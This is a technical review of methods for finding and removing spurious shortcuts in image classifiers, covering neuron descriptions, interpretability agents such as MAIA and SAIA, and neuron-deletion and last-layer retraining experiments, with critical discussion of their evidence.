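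The classifier had neurons for several valid signs of melanoma, but also one for scale bars, one for blue plasters and one for red skin. Red skin and plasters were highly relevant to the answer "not melanoma", and scale bars were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". All three were already on the spurious list, so the audit confirmed suspicions in a new classifier and located the neurons involved. This could save an auditor a lot of time, but it isn't evidence that the method would have found the plasters if they hadn't been on the list.

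The researchers labelled 40 of the layer's 512 neurons as spurious and deleted them. When they added a red tint to test pictures, accuracy on the non-melanoma pictures still fell by more than 20%. Evidently, information about redness also affects the classifier's answer through neurons they had not labelled as spurious.

### Discoveries without automatic descriptions

People can inspect a classifier's features directly if there are few enough of them. Wong and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced its last layer, which normally combines all 2,048 neurons for every class. They fitted new weights $\beta$ with the elastic net, which adds a penalty proportional to

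$$R_\alpha(\beta) = (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero. With 20 to 30 neurons per class on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

For each neuron, online workers then looked at pictures that strongly activated it, drawn from two classes. They wrote down any pattern the pictures shared and marked whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Using two classes was sensible, since pictures from one class share many things that don't activate the neuron. The workers found a pattern in 20% more cases for the new layer than for the original.

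The workers marked water as surroundings for "snorkel" and chain-link fences as surroundings for "ballplayer". When the researchers edited these into pictures of other things, the classifier with the new layer changed its answer to "snorkel" or "ballplayer". The workers hadn't been told to look for water or fences, so these are real discoveries. But no program wrote descriptions, and people had to look at every neuron. An auditor should also repeat the edits on the original classifier, because the new layer uses different weights. In Wong and colleagues' examples, the edits changed the original classifier's answer only in some cases.

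A second approach doesn't examine neurons. Augustin and colleagues generated pictures that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another doesn't. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one that uses CLIP and the class names. The CLIP classifier labelled waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and they found real photographs that produced the same mistakes. The CLIP classifier also labelled 14% of the viaduct pictures in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". Nobody had to suspect these problems in advance. But if both classifiers have learned the same shortcut, they will agree, and this method is likely to miss it.

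Bias-to-Text (B2T) and LADDER start from a classifier's mistakes or uncertain answers. B2T captions the misclassified pictures and looks for recurring words, such as "forest" for waterbirds on land. These methods need some pictures in which the shortcut fails. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the classifier can identify cows by the grass without making mistakes, so B2T has no misclassified pictures to caption. Inspecting neurons could still reveal the reliance on grass, which is probably the best reason to prefer that approach for this task.

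### Tests with a known shortcut

Researchers already know the shortcut in Waterbirds and in one use of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Waterbirds links the bird to the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men. Carnemolla and colleagues used both datasets to compare DEXTER with methods that work from the classifier's mistakes. DEXTER found words that strongly activate each class, and CLIP selected the pictures that match those words. The researchers then retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the worst results. The table gives accuracy for that group.

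| Method | How it finds the groups | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Doesn't look for groups | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| DRO | Receives the true groups | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| B2T with DRO | Captions of mistakes | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER | Uncertain answers | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| DEXTER with DRO | Words that activate a class | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER did slightly better than B2T on CelebA and slightly worse on Waterbirds, where LADDER came first. DEXTER found its words without any training pictures, which could help an auditor who receives only the classifier. But the ranking is weak evidence of which method discovers shortcuts best. Most of the methods that had to guess the groups scored higher than the one that received the correct groups, so differences of one or two points must come from something other than shortcut discovery, such as the training procedure. DEXTER's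 words also describe whole classes, and no method in the table describes hidden neurons.

In a separate experiment, people rated DEXTER's written reports. The researchers trained two classifiers to separate faces aged 20–29 from faces aged 50–59, one on a balanced training set and the other on a set with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. DEXTER generated 50 pictures for each age group, a language model captioned them, and a second copy of the model turned the captions into a report on possible bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the reports on the biased classifier average ratings of 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced one 3.89 and 3.88.

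The researchers had told the raters about the biases in the datasets. The ratings therefore show that informed readers found the reports clear and accurate, but not that the reports would have helped an uninformed reader discover the biases. The reports also closely resembled ones that the same language model wrote from the real training pictures, with a similarity of 0.85 to 0.92. Some of that similarity arises because both kinds of report describe faces of the same ages and come from the same captioning procedure.

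Wong and colleagues provide better evidence that people can learn something from a classifier's features without a hint. They showed workers five features that a classifier uses for an unnamed class, then asked which of three photographs the classifier would match best with that class. Workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse last layer and 35.6% with the original one, while guessing would give 33.3%. However, the workers saw pictures of the features rather than written descriptions, and they only had to predict the classifier's answer, which is easier than noticing that the reason for it is wrong.

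Heat maps and similar methods have a mixed record of detecting spurious features, according to Augustin and colleagues. They cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues titled *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. To test whether neuron descriptions do better, researchers could show people descriptions from a biased and an unbiased classifier in random order, without mentioning gender, and count how many of them name the shortcut. A second group would see only the classifiers' mistakes, and a third only the pictures that activate each neuron most.

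## Do agents that run experiments audit better than one-pass descriptions?

An interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to design and run experiments on another network. In the two main vision studies, MAIA (2024) and SAIA (2025), the agents did better than MILAN, which describes a neuron in one pass from a fixed set of pictures. MAIA's advantage was mostly in late layers, and SAIA's was on classifiers that researchers had built to depend on a particular attribute. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from letting the agent choose its own experiments. Neither study measured how often an agent reports a bias that doesn't exist.

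### From correlation to intervention

An exemplar set shows only which things appear together when a neuron fires. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron whose strongest pictures showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. The neuron could be detecting ties, chins or the expressions people adopt for formal portraits. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because ties and chins would keep appearing together. It takes an intervention, which changes one of them and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Over $n$ pictures $x_j$, the effect of a tie on the activation $a$ is

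$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_j \text{ with a tie}) - a(x_j \text{ without one})\bigr]$$

Describe-and-Dissect and LINE also test new pictures, but they follow a fixed procedure. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures. It writes short Python programs that measure the neuron's activation on any picture and call these tools:

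- a search for the 15 ImageNet validation pictures that most activate the neuron, with the active regions highlighted
- Stable Diffusion, for generating pictures
- InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes pictures or summarises what they have in common without knowing about the earlier experiments

For the formal-clothes neuron, MAIA began with the pictures that activated it most strongly and listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes. It then generated and edited pictures to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the activation, which favours ties over the other two. The paper also shows MAIA trying a bow tie on a pet and on a child to find out whether the response depends on who wears it.

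Such experiments can correct a description that names a chin instead of a tie, though they still cover only what activates the neuron.

### MAIA on 300 neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA and MILAN on 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and a version of CLIP's image network. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues then tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activation:

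1. GPT-4 wrote 14 picture prompts from each description. Seven should activate the neuron strongly, and seven had nothing to do with the description.

2. The researchers pooled the prompts from all three sources, which gave 42 per neuron.

3. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst.

4. DALL-E 3, an image generator, drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the activations.

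Pooling descriptions makes incomplete ones easier to expose. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but MILAN's description mentions only trains. If another description mentions dogs, the test images may include dogs, and MILAN's description may wrongly predict that those images will leave the neuron inactive. The test will probably miss the error if no description mentions dogs.

On average, the pictures that fitted MAIA's descriptions produced an activation of 3.50 in ResNet-152, compared with 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the human experts. In the same order, the figures were 3.41, 2.79 and 3.29 in CLIP, and 1.93, 1.03 and 1.97 in DINO. The results vary widely between layers. The table gives the average activation on the best-fitting pictures minus the average on the worst-fitting ones, calculated from the paper's layer results. A score of zero means that the descriptions did not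 predict activation.

| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first block | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152, last block | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| DINO, layer 3 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| CLIP, first block | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, last block | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

MAIA clearly outperforms MILAN in the late layers, where neurons tend to respond to objects and scenes. In the early layers shown here, neither the human nor the automatic descriptions were much use, perhaps because it is hard to predict from a phrase about an edge or a texture which whole pictures will contain it. The human scores for these layers are very uncertain, since the experts described only one to four neurons in each.

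MILAN is also a weak baseline. MAIA did no better than CLIP-Dissect when human raters judged a wider range of activations, probably because that test, unlike tests that use generated pictures, doesn't favour narrow descriptions. An auditor can expect MAIA to improve on MILAN, but there is little evidence that it improves on the best one-pass methods.

Replacing MAIA's image generator, Stable Diffusion, with DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on the best-fitting pictures from 3.56 to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 in CLIP, though it fell slightly in DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that better tools may improve MAIA. But DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures, so part of the gain may come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test.

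### Artificial neurons with known answers

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Each combines two existing programs, one that finds objects named in a text and one that outlines them. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two concepts. A third group responds to a concept only when another is present. For example, one neuron fires for grass only if there is also a dog, much like the neuron in the MILAN paper that fires for grass near animals.

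Online workers saw the correct answer and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and the human experts' to MILAN's in 83%. They chose MAIA's description over the experts' in 53%.

The paper gives an error margin of 0.1 percentage points for the 53%, which is far too small. The experts described about 21 of these neurons, and ten workers judged each comparison. With 210 independent judgements, the 95% margin would be about 7 points, so MAIA and the experts are effectively tied. The artificial neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones, because each responds to something that an object detector can find from its name. The researchers mention real neurons that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern, found in both flowers and bicycle tyres, which their artificial neurons can't imitate.

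### Looking for bias in a classifier's answers

MAIA can use the same tools to audit a classifier's output. The researchers gave it the probability that ResNet-152 assigns to one ImageNet class, and told it to look for pictures of that class with unusually low probabilities or for signs that the classifier prefers one kind of class member. For "Labrador retriever", MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA found the classifier likely to mislabel black Labradors. For "flagpole", MAIA found no clear preference.

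This approach measures the classifier's answer directly, so it avoids the gap between a neuron and that answer. But the evidence is only a few examples. The project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* calls them a preliminary demonstration, and the paper says the search revealed only broad categories of failure.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA needs human supervision. It sometimes draws conclusions from very few pictures and tries to confirm its first hypothesis. In one case, a single generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than any ImageNet picture had. MAIA stopped experimenting and wrote a description specific to that picture. The second copy of GPT-4V should reduce this bias, since it isn't given MAIA's hypothesis, but it can't make MAIA run another experiment. The researchers add that MAIA's failure to find a problem isn't evidence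 that the classifier has none.

### SAIA tests its own conclusions

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tried to correct this habit of stopping too early. Their agent, SAIA, audits the score that a model gives to one concept, such as "teddy bear", and works in rounds:

1. SAIA proposes attributes that might affect the score and tests them with tools like MAIA's, until it reaches a conclusion.

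2. A separate language model writes 20 picture prompts based on the conclusion. All include a teddy bear, but only ten include the attribute that should raise the score.

3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the audited model scores them.

4. If the two groups' average scores differ by enough, SAIA stops. Otherwise it receives the pictures and scores, forms new hypotheses and starts another round.

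In the paper's example, SAIA first concluded that the model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. But the highest-scoring test pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion.

Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. A round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3. At two to four rounds per class, auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take two to eight weeks.

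### What the 130 test models contain

To measure how often SAIA finds the right attribute, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on colour, material, setting and a person's age or gender. They programmed each reliance directly, rather than having the model learn it in training, by combining an object detector with a second program that checks for the chosen attribute. For example, when the detector finds a bird, a model that relies on beaches returns the detector's full score if the second program finds a beach and a reduced score if it doesn't.

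A parameter $\alpha$ controls the reduction, but the paper defines it inconsistently. It says that the model multiplies the score by $\alpha$ when the attribute is absent, but also that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance, which would fit multiplying by $1-\alpha$ instead. If the detector's score is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, multiplying by $\alpha$ gives 0.72, a weak preference for beaches, while multiplying by $1-\alpha$ gives 0.08, a very strong one.

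Most of the paper fits the reading that a model's score is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ when the attribute is missing. The researchers call 0.9 the harsher setting and 0.5 the softer one, and they report that accuracy hardly changes when $\alpha$ is small and collapses when it is large. However, the same appendix calls $\alpha = 1$ "no discount", which fits multiplying by $\alpha$ instead. The project page mentions only a discount "by a factor α", which could mean either. Under the more likely reading, SAIA's best results are for models that lose 90% of their score without the attribute, so those results are little evidence of how well it finds subtle shortcuts.

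These models also make the agent's task easier than a real audit because every attribute has a simple name and an effect that switches on or off completely. SAIA's instructions help the agent too, by stating that the classifier has biases to find and suggesting that it look at settings, demographics and spurious features. One of the two examples in the instructions is a classifier that prefers surfboards on a beach, and several of the test models rely on beaches.

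Every test model has a bias, so the benchmark can't show how often SAIA would report a bias in an unbiased classifier. If no conclusion passes the test within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that did best, so it could produce a confident-looking report of bias even when there is none. Li and colleagues could easily have measured how often this happens by running SAIA on the object detector without the attribute check.

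### How much does reflection help?

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with an agent like MAIA that used the same tools and language model but stopped after its first conclusion. They also compared it with the best conclusion from ten such agents run on each model, and with a MILAN-style method that was given only the highest-scoring pictures. To score a conclusion, they generated ten pictures that should get high scores from the model and ten that should get low scores, then counted how many scored as predicted. SAIA's scores rose over its rounds of revision and ended above those of all three alternatives. Its lead over the ten agents suggests that revising a conclusion is more useful than starting again.

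This measure favours SAIA, though, because SAIA keeps revising its conclusion until it passes nearly the same test. In another comparison, GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions was closer to the correct one. It chose SAIA's about 60% of the time against each alternative, where 50% would mean no difference. Reflection therefore helps, but the improvement looks modest on a measure that SAIA doesn't use to check itself.

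The benefit was larger in ten additional models that each relied on two attributes.

| Model's score is high when | SAIA found both attributes | MAIA-style agent found both |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes are present | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 5 |
| At least one is present | 1 of 5 models | 0 of 5 |

Models that need only one of the two attributes are probably closer to the shortcuts an auditor worries about. A classifier might recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass, so its score stays high if only one is removed. For a model that preferred benches either made of wood or on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which is related to wood but misses the beach. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA tends to stop after finding one attribute, and propose experiments that force it to search for more.

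### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians on crosswalks

The researchers also used SAIA on two trained models: CLIP, which scored how well a picture matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues then sorted real photographs by whether they had the attribute SAIA identified, and the table gives the average score for each group.

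| Model and concept | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction in both kinds of picture, but their sizes vary. For "teacher", the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.02 on real photographs. This gap may not be a flaw, because without a classroom or similar setting, a picture of a teacher is just a picture of a person. The pedestrian result is more worrying, since a self-driving car must also detect people who cross elsewhere.

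The large gap on real photographs doesn't prove that crosswalks cause the higher score. People on crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. To test the effect of the crosswalk alone, an auditor could paint over its stripes in a photograph, leave the person unchanged and run the detector again.

### Do generated pictures change only one thing?

Generated pictures have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A request for a pedestrian on a country road may produce a smaller pedestrian than a request for one on a crosswalk. Suppose the crosswalk adds 0.05 to the score and the pedestrian's larger size adds 0.16 (invented values). Together they account for the 0.21 difference in the table, and SAIA would attribute all of it to the crosswalk.

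Li and colleagues tested SAIA with two kinds of generator failure. In the first, they replaced half of its picture requests with blank text, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials, and often edited a real picture instead. This suggests that SAIA can usually detect obvious failures, but subtle ones, such as a pedestrian who is slightly too small, are much harder to notice.

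The second test, which came closer to the real difficulty, used an artificial model that recognises ties better when men wear them. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's requests to the image generator with "a man" or "a woman", and varied the share of "a man" from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the gender bias at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. Even without these changes, the generator almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie". The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model and an attribute that SAIA was instructed to consider.

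Editing an image leaves most of its content unchanged. But MAIA's editing program often failed at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and these failures sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion. An auditor should have people or a separate program check what changed in each pair of images. She could also include a control edit, such as repainting the road around the crosswalk without removing the stripes, to see whether editing alone lowers the score.

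*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) avoids the problem in one experiment by using dSprites, a collection of simple shapes whose size, orientation and position researchers can set separately. They can then compare two pictures that differ only in position. Photographs don't offer that control, and the paper includes a separate experiment on detecting attributes that an imperfect generator changes together.

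### Is it the agent or the experiments?

A one-pass method can also use experimental results if someone chooses the experiments beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compares such a method with an agent for explaining language models. The agent had to explain what individual components of a network contribute to six tasks that researchers had already analysed. It chose its own experiments and made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. In the one-pass version, the same language model received results from a fixed set of experiments, including interventions, and wrote its explanation immediately.

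The two versions agreed with the published explanations about equally well. In the studies of MAIA and SAIA, by contrast, the MILAN-style methods received only the pictures that produced the strongest activations, and no interventions. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from better data, and a fixed set of edited pictures might provide much of that advantage with fewer resources. Haklay and colleagues do see an advantage in their agent's ability to test whether a hypothesis held for new inputs, which the scores don't measure.

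They also found that a language model may have memorised the answer before it runs any experiments. When they asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about one of the six tasks, it listed specific components and their roles from memory. For another, it guessed an explanation close to the published one. The experiments still mattered, because performance on the memorised task fell substantially when more than 70% of the results were shuffled.

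In SAIA's audit of CLIP, the language model could have guessed "classroom" from the word "teacher" alone. SAIA did find some reliances that run against stereotype, such as a suit detector that scores suits higher on women, but it did worse on these than on the stereotypical ones. To check for guessing, an auditor could rerun the agent with the classifier's scores shuffled between pictures. If the agent still reports classrooms, its conclusion didn't come from the classifier. The auditor should also repeat each audit several times, since Haklay and colleagues found substantial differences between runs.

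Published explanations are also an imperfect standard. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, or part of a word, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to that word or part in only 42% of 150 examples. So an agent that disagrees with the experts may be right. In vision, Salient ImageNet has a similar limit, because its labels record what people saw in the pictures rather than the result of an intervention.

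### Automated audits in 2026

Agents modelled on MAIA are already part of other methods. Stammer and colleagues use one to name the features their method selects, and tell it to conclude after 25 rounds. A compact version of its instructions recommends only one to three prompts or edits per experiment. This saves computing time but increases the risk of drawing conclusions from small samples, which MAIA's creators warned about.

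Other researchers have automated the search for shortcuts with little or no human inspection. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and language models to look for unexpected associations in models that combine pictures with text. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and their connections. It counts a concept as spurious if the model relies on it for a class but the concept rarely appears with that class in a reference collection built from three datasets. The researchers report spurious concepts for "freight car" and "hummingbird". This rule needs no generated pictures, but it would probably miss a link as common as the one between cows and grass.

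## Does deleting the described neurons remove the shortcut?

The MILAN paper trained a classifier on images that often had the correct label written in a corner, then deleted 13 neurons that MILAN had described as responding to text. This recovered 44% of the accuracy the classifier lost when the words were misleading, so the deletion weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. Later papers report larger gains from methods that also retrain the last layer, and several of those methods don't use descriptions at all.

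### Thirteen text neurons

The experiment imitates an attack that Goh and colleagues described in 2021, in which a model labelled an apple "iPod" because somebody had written that word on it. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the researchers created the correlation themselves, so they knew what the shortcut was:

1. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the pictures.

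2. They trained a new ResNet18 on 90% of these pictures and kept the other 10% as validation pictures.

3. For the test, they took 100 other pictures per class and wrote a random class name, usually a wrong one, on every picture.

4. They had MILAN describe 1,024 neurons and selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".

5. They deleted each of the 300 on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on the validation pictures.

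6. They then deleted the neurons one after another, starting with those whose removal had done the least harm, and measured accuracy on the test pictures.

The classifier scored 69.9% without misleading text and 58.8% with it. Deleting the first 13 neurons raised the lower figure by 4.9 points, to 63.7%. The gain can be expressed as a share of all errors or as a share of the accuracy lost to the text:

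$$\frac{4.9}{100-58.8} \approx 12\% \qquad\qquad \frac{4.9}{69.9-58.8} \approx 44\%$$

The paper reports the 12% figure. The 44% figure is a better measure of the edit, because most of the remaining errors would occur even without any text in the picture.

Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to delete. When they decided using only validation accuracy, they stopped after eight neurons and recovered 3.1 points, or 28% of the lost accuracy. An auditor without misleading pictures should expect a gain closer to this lower figure.

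As a control, the researchers sorted all 1,024 neurons in the same way and deleted them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the sorting alone doesn't explain the gain. The two lists aren't quite comparable, though. The first 13 of 300 neurons are the least useful 4%, while the first 13 of 1,024 are the least useful 1% and may do almost nothing. A fairer control would draw 300 random neurons from the same layers, sort those, and repeat the draw many times.

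### Why the order may protect the shortcut

The validation pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so about half of them have the correct word in the corner, where reading it helps the classifier. A neuron that contributes a lot to reading will therefore look important, and the procedure will delete it late or never.

The invented example below shows how deleting the described neurons can still work. A written word adds 2.3 to the score of the class it names, with 1.5 coming through neuron A and 0.8 through neuron B. A clear picture of an apple adds 2.0 to "apple". An unclear one adds only 0.5 to "apple" and 1.6 to "pear".

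| Picture | All neurons | Without B | Without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear apple, "apple" written on it | apple 4.3: right | apple 3.5: right | apple 2.8: right |
| Unclear apple, "apple" written on it | apple 2.8, pear 1.6: right | apple 2.0, pear 1.6: right | apple 1.3, pear 1.6: wrong |
| Clear apple, "iPod" written on it | apple 2.0, iPod 2.3: wrong | apple 2.0, iPod 1.5: right | apple 2.0, iPod 0.8: right |

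The validation set contains only pictures like those in the first two rows. Deleting B does no harm on these pictures, so the procedure deletes it early, which also corrects the answer in the third row. Neuron A carries about twice as much of the shortcut as B, but the procedure keeps it because the classifier needs it for unclear apples. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, where the best edit left 287 of the 300 text neurons in place.

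The stopping rule has the same bias. The researchers chose the largest number of deletions before validation accuracy fell without recovering, and accuracy can fall because the classifier can no longer read the words. An auditor who knows about the text could write wrong words on some held-out pictures, delete neurons in order of how much their removal improves accuracy on those pictures, and keep other pictures for the final test.

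### Missing comparisons

The paper reports the edit for one trained network. With 1,000 test pictures, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The before-and-after comparison is probably more precise, because the researchers used the same pictures both times. But another network might spread its response to the text over different neurons, and only training more networks would show how much the gain varies.

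The researchers also report no count of text neurons in a network trained without the added words. They take the 300 text neurons they found, 29% of those examined, as confirmation that the classifier devoted substantial capacity to reading labels. Some of these neurons would probably exist anyway, since ordinary ImageNet pictures contain signs and packaging. Others may respond to sharp edges and have been described as "text" because the pictures that activated them had words in the corner. The auditor could train the same design on the same ten classes without added words, describe both networks with the same pictures, and compare the counts.

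The most important missing baseline is retraining. Anyone who knows that the words are always in the top-left corner can cover that corner in every training picture and retrain, which might recover more than 44% of the loss. Deleting neurons is more attractive when the training data is unavailable or when nobody can remove the unwanted feature from the pictures. The search for "text", "word" and "letter" also required knowing that the words were the shortcut, so the experiment tests whether descriptions help to repair a known shortcut.

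Comparing how often the classifier predicts the written word before and after the edit would measure the shortcut more directly. Overall accuracy also depends on everything else the 13 neurons did.

### MAIA keeps 22 neurons and retrains the last layer

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA for a similar purpose, but they chose which neurons to keep rather than which to delete. They trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed mostly appears with one kind of background in the training pictures, and the test pictures change the pairings.

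The last hidden layer has 512 neurons. The researchers fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and kept the 50 most informative neurons. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and selected 22 that seemed to predict a single breed whatever else was in the picture. Finally, the researchers trained a new last layer on those 22 neurons, using the original training data with its misleading backgrounds.

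| Neurons used in the last layer | Number | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original classifier | 512 | No | 73.1% |
| Chosen with the L1 penalty | 50 | No | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 70.5% ± 5 |
| Stricter L1 penalty | 22 | No | 75.7% |
| Chosen with MILAN's descriptions | 23 | No | 78.6% |
| Chosen with one-pass descriptions by GPT-4V | 23 | No | 69.0% |
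| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 83.7% |
| L1 penalty tuned on balanced data | 147 | Yes | 83.0% |
| L1 penalty, fitted on balanced data | 22 | Yes | 86.5% |

Without using any balanced data, in which breed and background are not linked, MAIA's selection of neurons came within 2.8 percentage points of the best accuracy achieved with such data. The resulting classifier made 39% fewer errors than the original. Of the 10.6-point gain in accuracy, 4.8 points came from reducing the layer to 50 neurons and refitting it, and 5.8 came from MAIA's choice among those 50.

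The controls are better than in the MILAN experiment. If the ±5 is a standard deviation and the random results are roughly normally distributed, fewer than 1 in 200 random choices would do as well as MAIA. About 1 in 20 would do as well as MILAN, so MILAN's result could be luck. The one-pass descriptions by GPT-4V did no better than a random choice, although MAIA uses the same language model. This suggests that MAIA's experiments made the difference, but the table reports only one selection per method, and an agent may choose different neurons on a second run.

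MAIA could also generate its own balanced data, which the table doesn't count. For example, it could generate pictures of the same breed on a beach and in the snow, which break the correlation between breed and background. This is an advantage over methods that need someone to collect such pictures. However, Spawrious is also computer-generated, so MAIA's pictures may resemble the test data more closely than they would resemble photographs.

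The result is also a new classifier. The 22 neurons have new weights, and any weak background signal in those neurons can still influence the answer.

### What happens to the worst group?

The average accuracy on Spawrious doesn't show whether one breed on one background still fails. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy instead. A group consists of all test pictures with the same label $y$ and the same spurious attribute $a$, such as waterbirds on land. For a classifier $f$,

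$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_{y,a})$$

where $D_{y,a}$ is the set of test pictures in that group. Calculating it requires knowing the shortcut and labelling the test pictures for it.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, improved this measure without describing any neurons. Their method looks at which neurons are active when the classifier makes mistakes. For neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer and class $y$, it computes

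$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on misclassified pictures} - \text{median activation on correctly classified pictures}$$

where all the pictures belong to class $y$. It sets a neuron to zero if this score is positive for any class, and retrains the last layer without it.

When a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, the waterbirds it gets wrong mostly stand on land. A forest neuron is therefore more active for the mistakes than for the correct answers, so its score is positive. A water neuron has a negative score for waterbirds but a positive one for landbirds, because the landbirds it gets wrong mostly have water behind them. The method therefore deletes both neurons. It could also delete a neuron for webbed feet if landbirds with similar feet are often among the mistakes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they delete don't respond only to spurious features.

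The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. "Last-layer retraining" refers to Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining the last layer on data balanced across the groups.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) |
| NeuronTune's retraining without deletions | None | 82.7% | 53.9% |
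| NeuronTune | None | 92.2% (94.4%) | 83.1% (92.0%) |
| NeuronTune, retrained on half the validation data | None | 92.5% (94.5%) | 87.3% (90.3%) |
| Last-layer retraining | For the validation data | 92.4% (94.9%) | 87.0% (92.6%) |

Retraining alone, on equal numbers of images from each class, produces about half of NeuronTune's gain on Waterbirds but less than a fifth on CelebA. Deleting neurons produces the rest. NeuronTune almost exactly matches the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining without needing group labels, although its average accuracy is slightly lower.

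Retraining one layer has a surprisingly large effect. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) cites evidence that networks still learn the features that define a class even when they rely more on spurious ones. If so, the earlier layers of a Waterbirds classifier can already distinguish the birds, and retraining the last layer only has to increase the weight on that information.

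Giving the real feature more weight doesn't remove the shortcut. In a simplified linear model, Zheng and colleagues show that their retraining brings the weight on the real feature closer to its ideal value but leaves the weight on the spurious feature unchanged. The classifier still uses the water, though it now gives more weight to the bird. An auditor who has to certify that a classifier ignores some feature, such as a person's sex, couldn't rely on high worst-group accuracy alone.

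A retrained layer can easily recover a weakened feature, as an experiment on CelebA showed. The researchers multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a factor before retraining.

| Factor | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.6 | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 73.0% | 93.9% |

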